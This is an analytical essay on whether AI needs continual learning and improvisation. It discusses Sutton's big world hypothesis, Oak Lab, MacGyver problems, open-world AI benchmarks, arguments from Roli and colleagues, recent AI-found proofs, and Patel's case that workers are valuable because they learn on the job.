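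Their example of an open-ended environment has infinitely many switches. Each switch adds a fixed but unknown amount to the reward. These amounts average −1 and have a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16% are positive. The agent may turn on any finite number of switches at once, and it sees only the total, plus noise. Turning on untested switches lowers the reward on average, but each switch the agent tests thoroughly raises its expected reward by about 0.08, because it can leave the bad ones off. There are always more switches to test, so an agent that limits itself to a fixed set, however large, eventually stops improving when it could have continued. The reward doesn't have to be unlimited, because a version where it is always 0 or 1 is still open-ended.

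This environment never changes, and the agent keeps learning only because there is so much to find out. In the flipping example, there is very little to find out, but the halfway learner has to keep adjusting because the target moves. Size and change are therefore separate reasons for continual learning. If the environment is large but unchanging, a developer may be able to freeze a good model and accept that it will stop improving. Change is more serious because it can make a frozen model worse than it was at release.

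### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, apply this argument to language models. David Silver led work on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's system for playing Go. He and Sutton accept that training on human writing has given models great breadth, but they argue that imitation alone cannot take a system far beyond what people already know. A model trained to imitate the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem with spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago might have used Newton's laws. People moved past each stage by testing ideas against the world.

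Silver and Sutton expect agents to do the same. An agent would live in one long stream of experience instead of a series of short conversations, and would act through computers and instruments as well as words. Its rewards would come from the consequences of its actions. Today, a human rater may judge a cake recipe by reading it, but such an agent would learn from whether people liked the cake. It would also build a model that predicts the effects of its actions, and correct the model when its predictions are wrong.

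A user could still set the goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the system could adjust the mixture if the user was unhappy with the results. Such an agent could track a person's sleep and diet for months and change its advice as it learned. Silver and Sutton contrast it with a fixed system, which may not detect that hardware has failed or that a pandemic has changed how people live.

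Their main evidence that experience can go further than imitation comes from games and mathematics. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

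These results support learning from experience, but they are much weaker evidence that learning must continue during deployment. AlphaZero learned before its matches and played them with fixed weights. A developer could likewise train a model on vast experience and then freeze it. Silver and Sutton also say in a footnote that adaptation may happen "by any means", including in-context learning. A model with fixed weights that adjusted its health advice by reading months of records could in principle satisfy them.

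Learning from the real world is also slow. Silver and Sutton note that a new drug has to go through lengthy trials no matter who designed it. An employer may find a model that has already read about a thousand similar cases more useful than one that has to discover them for itself.

### Oak Lab and the argument over simulation

In July 2026, Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build an agent that never stops learning. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI*, the agent is meant to have a trillion parameters and to learn and plan in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. The agent would learn from data as it arrives, without storing or replaying it.

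Oak Lab's first research post is about noise. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts all of a network's weights in response to every error, so the network learns noise along with the real pattern. Sutton and Javed's method, NetworkIDBD, is meant to assign credit only to signals that predict something. In their own tests, it found the real pattern where the standard method failed. Sutton's wider design, described in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), gives each weight its own learning speed and tunes that speed during use. In the flipping example, this tuning would set how far each weight moves toward the latest answer.

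OaK stands for "options and knowledge". An option is a skill that takes many steps, such as getting to the airport, and the knowledge includes predictions of where each option will lead. According to notes on the design by the blogger galtay, the agent builds new features out of old ones, ranks them, and sets itself a subproblem for each of the most useful. It then learns to solve the subproblems, predicts the results of using the solutions, and plans with those predictions. Sutton wants these predictions to answer questions like whether a certain job will make someone happy, according to *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton* (Hu, 2026), which reports on a talk in Shanghai. He also admitted that nobody can build OaK yet, and said AGI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

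Meinert and colleagues, in October 2026, list ten properties they would like a continual learner to have, including lasting memory, bounded use of storage and the ability to keep learning without losing old skills. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent shows all ten. They don't claim that all ten are necessary, so this is better evidence that the research programme is unfinished than that existing systems cannot learn.

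In the August interview, Sutton and Javed also criticized synthetic data, training examples that a model or simulator generates. According to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix ...*, Sutton said that nobody can generate synthetic data for other people's minds and that any simulation of the physical world is "microscopic" compared with the real thing. He also objected that someone has to choose what to generate, which brings back the human judgement he wants learning to replace.

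His objection is strongest where a simulator leaves out something important, such as how a particular customer will react to a late payment. It is weaker in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Developers already use synthetic data on a large scale. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens (pieces of text), and Nvidia has released a set of about 10 trillion. The Next Web also cites two compatible findings. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on their own output get worse, and Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this doesn't happen if the synthetic data is added to the human data instead of replacing it.

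Silver, Sutton's co-author on the era of experience, is relying on simulation. He left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI startup*, January 2026). Sequoia Capital's October 2026 interview, *A Superlearner for the Age of Experience*, describes his plan for an agent that starts out knowing nothing and discovers language, mathematics and science by itself. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, and the successor Silver trained without them surpassed it in under two days. He expects strong evidence for his approach within a year and superintelligence within three.

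Go, however, is a closed environment that can be simulated perfectly because its rules define everything that can happen. Silver's plan depends on simulated worlds being rich enough for what a system learns in them to carry over to the real world, which Sutton doubts. If Silver is right, a system could do much of its learning before release, and the big world hypothesis would matter less in practice.

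### What broad training covers

Language models are the best evidence that a system can learn a great deal in advance. With one set of weights, a model can write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise contracts. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton himself regards the models as an unexpected scientific breakthrough, but puts them at only about a quarter of intelligence. The Next Web reports a different claim, that language accounts for about a quarter. The figure is Sutton's judgement and isn't based on a measurement.

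Broad training works because the world, though enormous, is repetitive. A model that has learned how invoices, contracts and complaints usually go can handle many it has never seen. The number of separate facts in the world is therefore a poor guide to how much of it a fixed model can handle.

Training cannot cover facts that nobody has written down or that don't exist yet. Public text doesn't include, for example, one manager's wish to see every invoice above a certain sum. A system has to learn such facts on the job, though general knowledge helps it recognise and use them. Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, similarly argues that imitating people gives a model a good starting point for learning from experience later. Sutton doesn't reject prior knowledge either, and part of the August interview is about why prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". He and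 Patel disagree mostly about how much human data should shape the starting point, and much less about whether a model should learn from experience afterwards.

### How quickly knowledge goes out of date

A fixed model also needs the world to stay the same for long enough. Suppose the number in the flipping example changes only every 1,000 steps, and a developer resets the model's guess to the right value every 100. After each flip, the guess stays wrong for about 50 steps on average, with a loss of 4 at each step, so the average loss over all steps is 0.2. The halfway learner's would be only 0.005. But the developer's model still does far better than the best constant guess, and if continual learning is expensive or risky, an occasional reset may be the better choice.

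The knowledge used at work goes out of date at very different speeds. Arithmetic doesn't change, and tax rules change perhaps once a year, so a developer who regularly releases a new model can keep up with both. A firm's suppliers, staff and unwritten rules may change every week. They also differ from firm to firm, and the developer may never hear about them. Faster retraining on public data wouldn't help. The system has to get this information at the firm, either by learning or by reading notes.

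Other agents are another source of change. Meinert and colleagues point out that when an agent's partners are also learning, they change in response to experience and possibly to the agent itself. If a model handles a supplier's complaints about late payment well, the supplier may start to complain differently. Making every agent larger wouldn't end this change, because each agent's partners would be larger too. This may be the best reason to expect that the world will stay too big to learn in advance, however much computing power developers have.

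People, too, do most things with knowledge they acquired long ago. An experienced accountant may learn very little in an ordinary week, and evolution fixed much of how she sees and moves before she was born. So an intelligent system doesn't always have to be learning much. But when the accountant's firm changes its software, she can learn the new software and still remember it a month later. Someone with severe amnesia may reason and talk well about what is in front of him, but be unable to keep a job like hers without a lot of help from other people or notes.

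Some developers accept that models need to keep learning but doubt that this will be hard. According to Transformer, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". If so, Sutton and Javed could be right that models need to keep learning but wrong that this will require thoroughly reworking deep learning.

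## The argument that unforeseen problems call for improvisation

Learning from a problem helps when the problem recurs. If a problem occurs only once and must be solved quickly, what a person learns from it comes too late to use, so she has to improvise a solution from what she already knows. This is a reason to count improvisation as a requirement for general intelligence separate from learning.

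The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought people improvise nearly all the time. In his essay *Improvisation* (1976), he argued that no situation repeats an earlier one exactly, so anyone who acts intelligently is partly applying an old skill and partly making up a response to fit the occasion. Most conversation is improvised in this way, since people rarely know what they will say until the other person has spoken.

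Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, came to a similar view by filming people as they struggled with a photocopier. The copier's help system treated whatever they did as steps in a plan. When users misread an instruction, the system often carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman concluded that people use plans as a resource but don't simply carry them out. A canoeist may study the rapids from the bank and choose a route, but once in the water she steers in response to the current.

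### Moving a block without touching it

Ryle and Suchman described improvisation but didn't define it precisely enough to program. Sarathy and Scheutz (2018) offer a formal definition in *MacGyver Problems*, named after the television hero who gets out of trouble with whatever is lying around. The definition uses the terms of automated planning, in which a problem consists of possible states, actions, a rule for what each action does, a starting state and a goal.

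Let *W*, the agent's world, contain everything that its body could sense and do. Let Σ be the part of *W* that it currently knows about. R(*W*) is the set of states the agent could reach from its starting point if it knew everything in *W*, and R(Σ) is the set it can reach with what it knows now. In simplified notation, a goal *g* poses a MacGyver problem when

*g* is in R(*W*) but not in R(Σ).

From the agent's point of view, the goal is impossible. Further planning with the same model won't help, so the agent has to extend the model by observing, taking advice or trying things out.

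Sarathy and Scheutz illustrate this with Cup World, a table with a block and a cup on it. A robot with a gripper knows one action, pick-and-place, which bundles together reaching, grasping, lifting, moving over, setting down and releasing. It can easily move the block from location L1 to location L3. The MacGyver problem is to do so without touching the block. One way to solve it runs as follows:

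1. The robot splits pick-and-place into its six parts and plans again. This fails, because every plan it finds includes grasping the block.
2. It sets itself an easier goal, which is to move the block without picking it up.
3. Its rule for moving an object across the table says that it must be holding the object in the air. It drops this condition and gets a new action, nudge.
4. It nudges the cup and notices that the cup has changed places without leaving the table. It can now reach the easier goal, though its gripper still touches the block.
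5. It relaxes other rules. Setting something down normally requires a clear spot, but the robot turns the cup over and sets it down on top of the block. The block disappears from view.
6. The robot makes up a relation, P, between the block, the cup and the location to account for the disappearance, and a new action, cover, that brings P about. A person may later tell it that the word for P is "enclosed".
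7. By experimenting further, it finds that a block moves along with a cup that encloses it. It now has an action called scoot, and it scoots the block to L3.

This was a blueprint written by hand, and Sarathy and Scheutz said that nobody yet had a general solution to such problems. They also showed that it can take an impractical amount of computation to tell whether a problem is a MacGyver problem. A stuck robot therefore usually can't find out in advance whether a solution exists, so it has to rely on rules of thumb like those in the example, such as splitting up familiar actions and paying attention to anything odd.

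Whether a problem counts as a MacGyver problem depends on the agent. Cup World isn't one for a person who has caught a spider under a glass, because she already knows about scooting. It probably isn't one for a language model either, since people have written a lot about spiders and glasses. Broad training therefore means an agent needs to improvise less often, just as it needs to learn less often.

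### Changing the rules in the middle of a game

Sarathy and Scheutz's robot faces a new goal in a familiar setting. Research on open-world AI deals mostly with settings that change while the goal stays the same. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as the study of sudden, unannounced changes that make an agent perform worse because its designers didn't foresee them. The agent has to detect, characterise and adapt to the change by itself, with little time and few examples. Collecting data from a company's self-driving cars, retraining the software and sending out a new version doesn't count, because the developers are doing the adapting.

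Much of the research came out of SAIL-ON, a DARPA programme that ran from 2019 to 2023. A weakness of earlier tests was that the people who built an agent often also chose the surprises. DARPA gave the two jobs to separate teams. Ten teams built agents, and six others secretly devised changes to games such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds, and to tasks like recognising images. Holder and colleagues illustrate the types of change with chess. The board might gain extra columns, captured pieces might return after a delay, or a player who captures a piece might lose one of her own.

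In a trial, an agent plays a series of ordinary games, and at some point the rules change without warning. A baseline agent, which has no means of adapting, goes through the same series. Two ratios measure how well the adaptive agent copes:

NRP = adaptive agent's performance after the change / baseline's performance before it

PTI = adaptive agent's performance after the change / (that performance + baseline's performance after the change)

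Suppose the baseline wins 80% of its games before the change and 20% afterwards, and the adaptive agent wins 40% afterwards. NRP is 40/80 = 0.5, so the adaptive agent wins half as often as the baseline did before the change. PTI is 40/(40 + 20) = 0.67; a score of 0.5 would mean that adapting made no difference. The evaluators also calculated NRP for the first tenth of the games after the change, and PTI for both the first tenth and the last. The early scores come closest to measuring improvisation, and an improvement between the first tenth and the last suggests learning.

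The programme's results don't fit neatly with the sequence of detecting, characterising and adapting. Holder and colleagues report that agents' performance did not depend directly on detecting the change accurately, and that characterising it didn't significantly help them adapt. Some agents with no means of adapting coped well because their methods didn't rely on whatever had changed. Similarly, a clerk who enters a supplier by account number can get the payment through without working out that an apostrophe caused the trouble.

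*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), one of the experiments that Holder and colleagues summarise, compared agents with people in a version of Angry Birds. The player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs and cannot control a bird once it is in the air. The experiment combined five physical situations (one force, several forces, rolling, falling and sliding) with eight surprises, which gave 40 kinds of task in which the player could not avoid the surprise. Each had an ordinary counterpart with a different solution, so an agent couldn't succeed by repeating what had worked before.

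Gamage and colleagues tested 11 agents: three that followed hand-written strategies, two that learned as they played, two that had learned beforehand, three designed to adapt and one that acted at random. People did far better than any of them. Some agents that were good at the ordinary tasks did significantly worse after a surprise, and those that could adapt usually did so more slowly than people. But the agents date from 2023 or earlier, and AI systems have since become far better at handling unfamiliar environments. The experiment suggests that an agent can be good at a task but bad at coping with changes to it. It is weaker evidence that machines in general cope badly with change.

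### An engine block and a coconut

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that no algorithm can improvise as living things do. Their argument is about affordances, the uses that an object or situation offers to a particular agent. A screwdriver is for tightening screws, but it can also open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block drives a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, its cylinders can hold bottles of wine, and its corners can crack open a coconut.

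Roli and colleagues say that nobody can list all the uses of an engine block beforehand, or deduce one use from another. For example, you can't deduce from its use as a paperweight that it can also crack open coconuts. They argue that an algorithm works by deduction within an ontology, a set of categories and properties that somebody has fixed in advance. It can combine these in new ways, but it can't discover a property that was not at least implicitly among them. They conclude that algorithms cannot be generally intelligent, because general intelligence requires finding new uses for things.

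They apply this to a robot that has to open coconuts with only an engine block. By moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it wouldn't know that these properties mattered, or that shifting the block to the left did not. If the solution takes several steps, the robot gets no sign of progress until the coconut breaks, so success is "blind luck".

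The conclusion is very strong because it covers every program that could run on an ordinary computer, including programs nobody has written yet. Roli and colleagues allow that it might not apply to machines built from living cells.

#### Listing the uses of a thing

The claim that nobody can list every use of an object in advance is plausible, but its meaning depends on how strictly one reads "can". *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) examines a general version of the claim. Stuart Kauffman and others call something unprestatable if nobody can state beforehand even what the possibilities are. This is a stronger condition than unpredictability, since a die roll is unpredictable even though its six possible outcomes are known.

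Palessandro treats any everyday description of a system as a way of grouping its detailed states. Two switches, for example, have four states between them, which can be grouped in 15 ways. Ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways. The number grows very quickly, but for a finite system a computer with enough time could list every grouping. In the strict sense, then, only an infinite system can be unprestatable. For finite systems the obstacle is practical, though it can still be overwhelming.

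Palessandro then describes an infinite system for which a complete list is available but doesn't help. The system has an endless row of hidden switches and a display that shows at most one at a time. A computer runs an endless series of numbered programs, doing a little of each in turn. Whenever program *n* finishes, the display shows switch *n*. Predicting the display therefore requires knowing the setting of switch *n* only if program *n* eventually finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. So although every switch is on the list, no algorithm can determine for every switch whether it will ever matter.

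This supports Roli and colleagues' claim that considerations can arise that nobody could have identified beforehand. But it also weakens their conclusion, because Palessandro's system is an algorithm, and a computer can calculate what it does at any given step. Organisms are therefore not the only things that can be unprestatable in this sense. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, maintain that current AI systems are unpredictable but not unprestatable. They could answer that truly new possibilities would be like new switches, and that Palessandro's row of switches never changes.

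A simpler reply is that improvising doesn't require a list of each object's uses. Someone who wants to open a coconut starts from that goal, decides she needs something hard and heavy with a corner, and looks around the garage. An engine block's use as a nutcracker follows fairly well from its weight, hardness and shape, though not from its use as a paperweight. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could find this use if it were given the block's relevant properties, a rule about breaking things and the fact that coconuts break. In 2022 they could reasonably doubt that programmers would supply all this for every object. Language models have since learned a huge number of such facts from text, without anyone writing them as rules.

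#### Working in a predefined space

Roli and colleagues compare a program's possibilities to what can be built with Lego. The bricks allow an enormous number of constructions, but all of them follow from how the bricks fit together. A child with sticky tape and a cutter can do things the designers never provided for, and then nobody can say in advance what the parts are.

The strength of this argument depends on how small the parts are. A program that represents each brick as a unit with studs on top can't represent a brick cut in half, but one that represents bricks as pieces of plastic with a certain shape can. A language model's outputs are also predefined in a sense, because they are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. But the same is true of everything that anyone can write in English, including any explanation of a future invention, so this limit rules out very little.

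In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) define open-ended intelligence as the capacity to search through everything that a small set of basic operations, such as comparing and retrieving, can produce under rules for combining them. They hypothesise that these combinations yield an unbounded space of solutions. Such a space would keep a program from running out of new things to do, but it could still exclude some solutions, just as the infinite set of even numbers excludes the odd ones.

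*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (October 2026) raises a different difficulty. It accepts that a short, fixed program can generate endless complexity, for instance by running through every branch of a tree, but argues that this isn't open-ended intelligence because the program never chooses between branches. On this view, an intelligent system has to commit to one path, and each commitment has to add information that nobody could have compressed into its earlier history. This is a good reason not to treat variety alone as a sign of intelligence. The argument is weaker against a program at work in the world, because each new letter, measurement or error message may bring in information that the program did not contain.

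It also matters little that algorithms "operate deductively", because a program can apply fixed rules at every step and still reach conclusions that don't follow from its evidence. A spam filter's verdict is a guess, which can be wrong even when the filter runs perfectly. The relation P in Cup World was also a guess. The robot started without any notion of enclosure and invented one because a block had disappeared.

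#### Wanting something

These arguments also rest on the claim that an algorithm cannot want anything. An organism has to keep itself alive, so some things are good for it and others bad, and this lets it pick out what is relevant. According to Roli and colleagues, nothing matters to an algorithm, and its standard of success comes from its designers. The 2024 article *Naturalizing relevance realization* develops this point and argues that no algorithm can completely capture how living things judge what is relevant.

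Roli and colleagues also say that an algorithm's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so that nothing it does comes from the "historicity" of its internal organisation. In *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a commenter replied that this phrase seems to be an obscure way of saying "memory", and that language models have plenty of it in their weights and their context. This is a fair reply to the remark about history, but it doesn't show that a model wants anything.

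A system may not need to choose its own goals to improvise, though. The clerk who got the payment through by noon was pursuing her manager's goal, and she might not have cared about the supplier. In Roli and colleagues' own example, the robot has been told to open coconuts, and they still say that it can't find out how. If they are right, it doesn't fail for lack of a goal. A system that couldn't choose its own goals might fall short of general intelligence on some definitions, but that would be a separate failing from being unable to improvise.

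Roli and colleagues consider the objection that a sophisticated algorithm might behave so much like an organism that nobody could tell the difference. They concede that their argument might then have no practical importance, but reply that their theory still explains more about living things. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a similar point in reply to Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argued that it is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human brain. He answers that a machine only needs to do the same work, by whatever means. If so, theory alone won't settle the matter, and it makes sense to look at what machines have done.

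### The stuck drawer

Several tests require language models to find unusual uses for everyday things. The best known is the MacGyver dataset, which Yufei Tian and colleagues released in 2023. Solving its problems requires overcoming functional fixedness, the tendency to see only an object's normal use. Tian and colleagues found that the models of the time often proposed physically impossible actions.

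*AGC-Bench* (2026) quotes a problem in which the drawer of a metal desk has slipped out of line and will hardly open. The contents of the drawer must not be damaged, and the tools include a bottle of water, a keyring, a pair of pyjamas, a hand towel, a bottle opener, a pair of scissors, a paint roller and an ice cube tray. One could, for example, wrap the bottle opener in the towel and use it as a lever to ease the drawer back onto its runners.

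It isn't obvious how to score such answers. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) had people rank solutions by how inventively they used the tools, ignoring whether they would work. Cutting a rope with a knife is in the lowest tier. Spinning toothbrush bristles in a drill to polish scratched spectacles is in the highest, though it might well ruin the spectacles. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) has a separate scale for whether a solution would work. Some of the problems have no solution, and an answer gets the lowest mark if it treats a solvable problem as unsolvable or vice versa. For improvisation, whether a solution works matters more than how inventive it is, because the aim is to solve the problem.

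Two papers from May 2026 examined why models fail at these tasks. *CreativityBench* (2026) used 100 of the MacGyver problems to test whether models lacked guidance on how to proceed or had a poor grasp of physical objects and their uses. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) added a picture to each of 100 such problems and compared a plain request for a solution with one that led the model through the properties and possible uses of each object. The extra guidance modestly improved creativity, use of the tools and respect for the problem's conditions, but models could still suggest a plausible use for a part without checking that it had the right physical properties.

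This is almost the opposite of what one would expect from Roli and colleagues' argument. The models readily produced unusual uses, which is supposed to be impossible for an algorithm. But they did not check those uses carefully, even though checking is closer to the deduction that algorithms are supposed to be good at.

Neither finding is strong evidence, however. The model tested on the illustrated problems was GPT-4.1-mini, a small 2025 model far behind the best systems of late 2026. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged its answers, and nobody tried them on a real drawer. Many household tips are also online, so a use that looks inventive may have been in the training data. The coconut example may now be in training data too, because Roli and colleagues published it.

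### Proofs that nobody had found

An open mathematical problem has no existing proof to copy. Roli and colleagues argued in 2022 that an algorithmic search cannot entirely capture how mathematicians make discoveries. They cited Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem and compared the work to stumbling around a series of dark rooms until he found the light switch in each. They interpreted each switch as an insight and wrote that "the insight itself is not algorithmic".

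In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In November, a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). Later that month, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts counts it among the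 two big open problems in optimization in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). Computer programs have checked all three results.

Those who see invention here can point out that experts had long known exactly what they wanted to prove but had not managed to prove it. If knowing the rules of logic were enough, someone would have succeeded years ago. Nobody had identified the missing steps, so by the standard that Roli and colleagues apply to Wiles, the systems must have invented some of them.

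Those who see this as search can reply that mathematicians had already stated the problems exactly. A formal proof is a finite string of symbols that a program can check, so a simple program could go through all possible strings in order of length and eventually find any proof that exists. In that sense, the proofs were already in a predefined space. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a milder case. AlphaGo, guided by the rules of Go and the results of its own games, reached parts of the game that people had hardly explored. But people had invented Go, and its rules already allowed every move AlphaGo made.

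By this reasoning, Wiles was merely searching too, because a formal version of his proof is in the same list of strings. The agents also can't have found a proof in 88 hours by going through the list. With 50 different symbols, there are about 10^1699 strings of 1,000 symbols, and proofs of hard theorems are much longer than that. The agents must have been very good at telling which ideas were worth pursuing, which is the kind of judgement that Roli and colleagues reserve for organisms.

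Mathematicians also do much of their inventing by defining new concepts. With the right concept, a proof that nobody could have found may become fairly short, even though the definition in one sense adds nothing to the formal system, since anyone can replace the new word with a longer expression in the old ones. The robot in Cup World benefited in the same way when it made up a relation for a block under a cup. "Search" and "invention" may often describe the same achievement, with "search" stressing that the answer was possible from the start and "invention" stressing that nobody knew where to look.

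Live Science reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method for Navier–Stokes after hearing about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the Navier–Stokes proof is weaker evidence of machine invention than the other two results.

The proofs are good evidence against the claim that only organisms can make mathematical discoveries, but much weaker evidence about problems that nobody has stated exactly. The agents had exact statements to prove, and a proof checker can reject a bad proof immediately and at no expense. A clerk whose manager tells her to sort out a bankrupt customer has neither advantage, and she may not learn of a mistake until the customer's lawyers write to her several months later.

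## The argument that workers are useful because they learn on the job

Employers usually hire a new clerk for what she will be able to do in six months, when she knows the suppliers, the manager's habits and the faults of the software. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, built the best-known economic case for continual learning on this observation in a June 2025 essay. He argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, study their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and that raw intelligence matters less. In his view, a language model may start out better than the average person at many tasks, but it doesn't improve the way an employee does.

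Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help with his podcast by tidying transcripts, picking out clips and co-writing essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, but the bigger problem was that he couldn't coach them. Rewording their instructions produced nothing like the improvement he had seen in his human editors, who noticed small things for themselves and thought hard about what the audience liked.

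Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written instructions alone. Normally a child blows into the instrument, listens and adjusts. In his example, the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads these instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. When that student fails too, the teacher improves the instructions for the next one. Patel says that no child will learn to play this way, however good the instructions become.

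His argument about jobs has three premises:

1. A job consists largely of small skills that are particular to one workplace and keep changing.
2. Training a model separately for each of these skills costs more than it is worth.
3. Written notes lose much of what practice teaches.

Patel concludes that a model that doesn't learn in use can take over many tasks but can't replace most workers. He guessed that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Nathan Lambert, replying in his newsletter Interconnects, expects that larger systems will become indistinguishable from human learners anyway. Evidence could refute any of Patel's three premises.

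### Skills that belong to one workplace

Temporary staff offer a way to test how much a job depends on local skills, because they arrive with general skills but no knowledge of the firm. The first premise would be true of a job if an experienced temp needed months to catch up with the clerk she replaced, but false if she did nearly as well on her first day, since local skills would then matter little.

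Patel's own remarks give reasons both to accept and to doubt that workers are useful because they learn on the job. In an interview in November 2025, he suggested that new researchers at an AI company probably take six months to become worth their cost. A month later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he quoted the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled and enterprising immigrants manage to fit into an economy "immediately". Byrnes meant that a true AGI would not need decades to spread through the economy either. But people who are useful immediately must be relying mostly on what they learned elsewhere, and a fixed model can have that kind of knowledge too. The premise is probably true of some jobs, such as personal assistant, and much less true of others.

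### The price of teaching one small thing

At a dinner Patel attended, a biologist said that AI would struggle with part of her recent work, which was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of white blood cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model to do it. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because each lab prepares its slides in its own way. A model would need training for this lab's slides and then more training for each new small task in the lab, while a person just needs someone to explain what to look for.

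Whether separate training is worthwhile depends on its price. Suppose a technician who earns £20 an hour spends ten minutes a day checking slides, or about 40 hours a year. Automating the task would save £800 a year. If the training costs £5,000, the lab needs more than six years to recover the money, and it may have changed its slides by then. If a model can collect its own examples and train overnight for £50, the lab recovers the money in about three weeks. The second premise would be false if models could turn a manager's ordinary feedback into cheap training for most of the small tasks in a job.

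Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks this is feasible. In a reply to Patel, he guessed that some simple extra training would solve the podcast problems and that an AI could run the training itself, though no company had yet made this easy to do. He thinks people learn on the job in much the same way, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models judged their own work less reliably than people did and learned less from each example, but Greenblatt saw both as differences of degree that were already shrinking.

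A specially trained model may also be expensive to run. Computers run a large model efficiently only when they produce thousands of outputs at once from the same weights. Patel estimates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) that the most efficient number for DeepSeek V3 is above 2,400. A big company with its own model could generate that much work, but a single user might pay a hundred times as much per output as someone using a shared model. This problem would mostly disappear if a firm's knowledge fitted into an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared model.

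Patel also cites as evidence that AI companies pay suppliers to build environments where models practice using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. But accountants can learn on the job and still go to college, because it is more efficient to teach the common part once. Patel accepts this for widely used tools such as browsers, and replies that most jobs also need company-specific skills. That may be right, but then the spending on common skills is weak evidence of whether models will be able to learn the company-specific ones.

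### What the notes leave out

Patel gives an example of notes failing in programming, where they ought to work well. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compresses a long session into a summary. Patel found that it would then often undo an improvement the two had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it. A fuller summary would have helped, but no summary can give a beginner on the saxophone control over her lips and breath.

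The third premise depends on how much of a job, like playing the saxophone, can't be taught through written instructions. A manager can ask in one sentence to see every invoice above a certain sum, but a good video editor may be unable to explain why one clip works and another doesn't. When Patel co-wrote essays with a model, its suggestions were bad at first but improved after he rewrote a paragraph or so himself. The model had learned something about his taste from examples, but lost it when the session ended.

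The story also treats every student as a complete beginner, and a language model isn't one. A closer comparison might be a line of professional saxophonists who each play an unfamiliar piece once and pencil advice on the score for the next player. Their notes would be far more useful because the readers already know how to play.

One could refute the premise by showing that a fixed model, given several months of notes from one workplace, improves as much as a person does over the same period. *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), by the AI company Engram, reports an experiment relevant to part of this question. Engram gave models a fixed set of high-quality notes and a carefully tuned prompt, then trained them by reinforcement learning to use the notes. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, and the trained models also beat leading models that had the same notes.

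This supports Patel's view that good notes are not enough without practice. But the models partly learned a general skill, such as choosing which notes to read and when to check the original documents, and the gains lasted when the notes changed. So a developer might be able to teach that skill once, before release, and not update the weights afterwards. Engram was also testing its own method, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

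### A head start against steady improvement

Even if all three premises are true, Patel's conclusion doesn't quite follow, because it also requires that a worker's gains from practice outweigh the model's head start. Suppose a new editor's skill starts at four out of ten and rises by half a point a month until it reaches nine. She catches up with a model that stays at five after two months, but needs eight months to catch up with one that stays at eight. If editors usually leave after six months, they leave before their learning makes them better than the second model. A model that doesn't learn could therefore replace people in jobs with high turnover, or wherever its skill is close to the best that anyone achieves.

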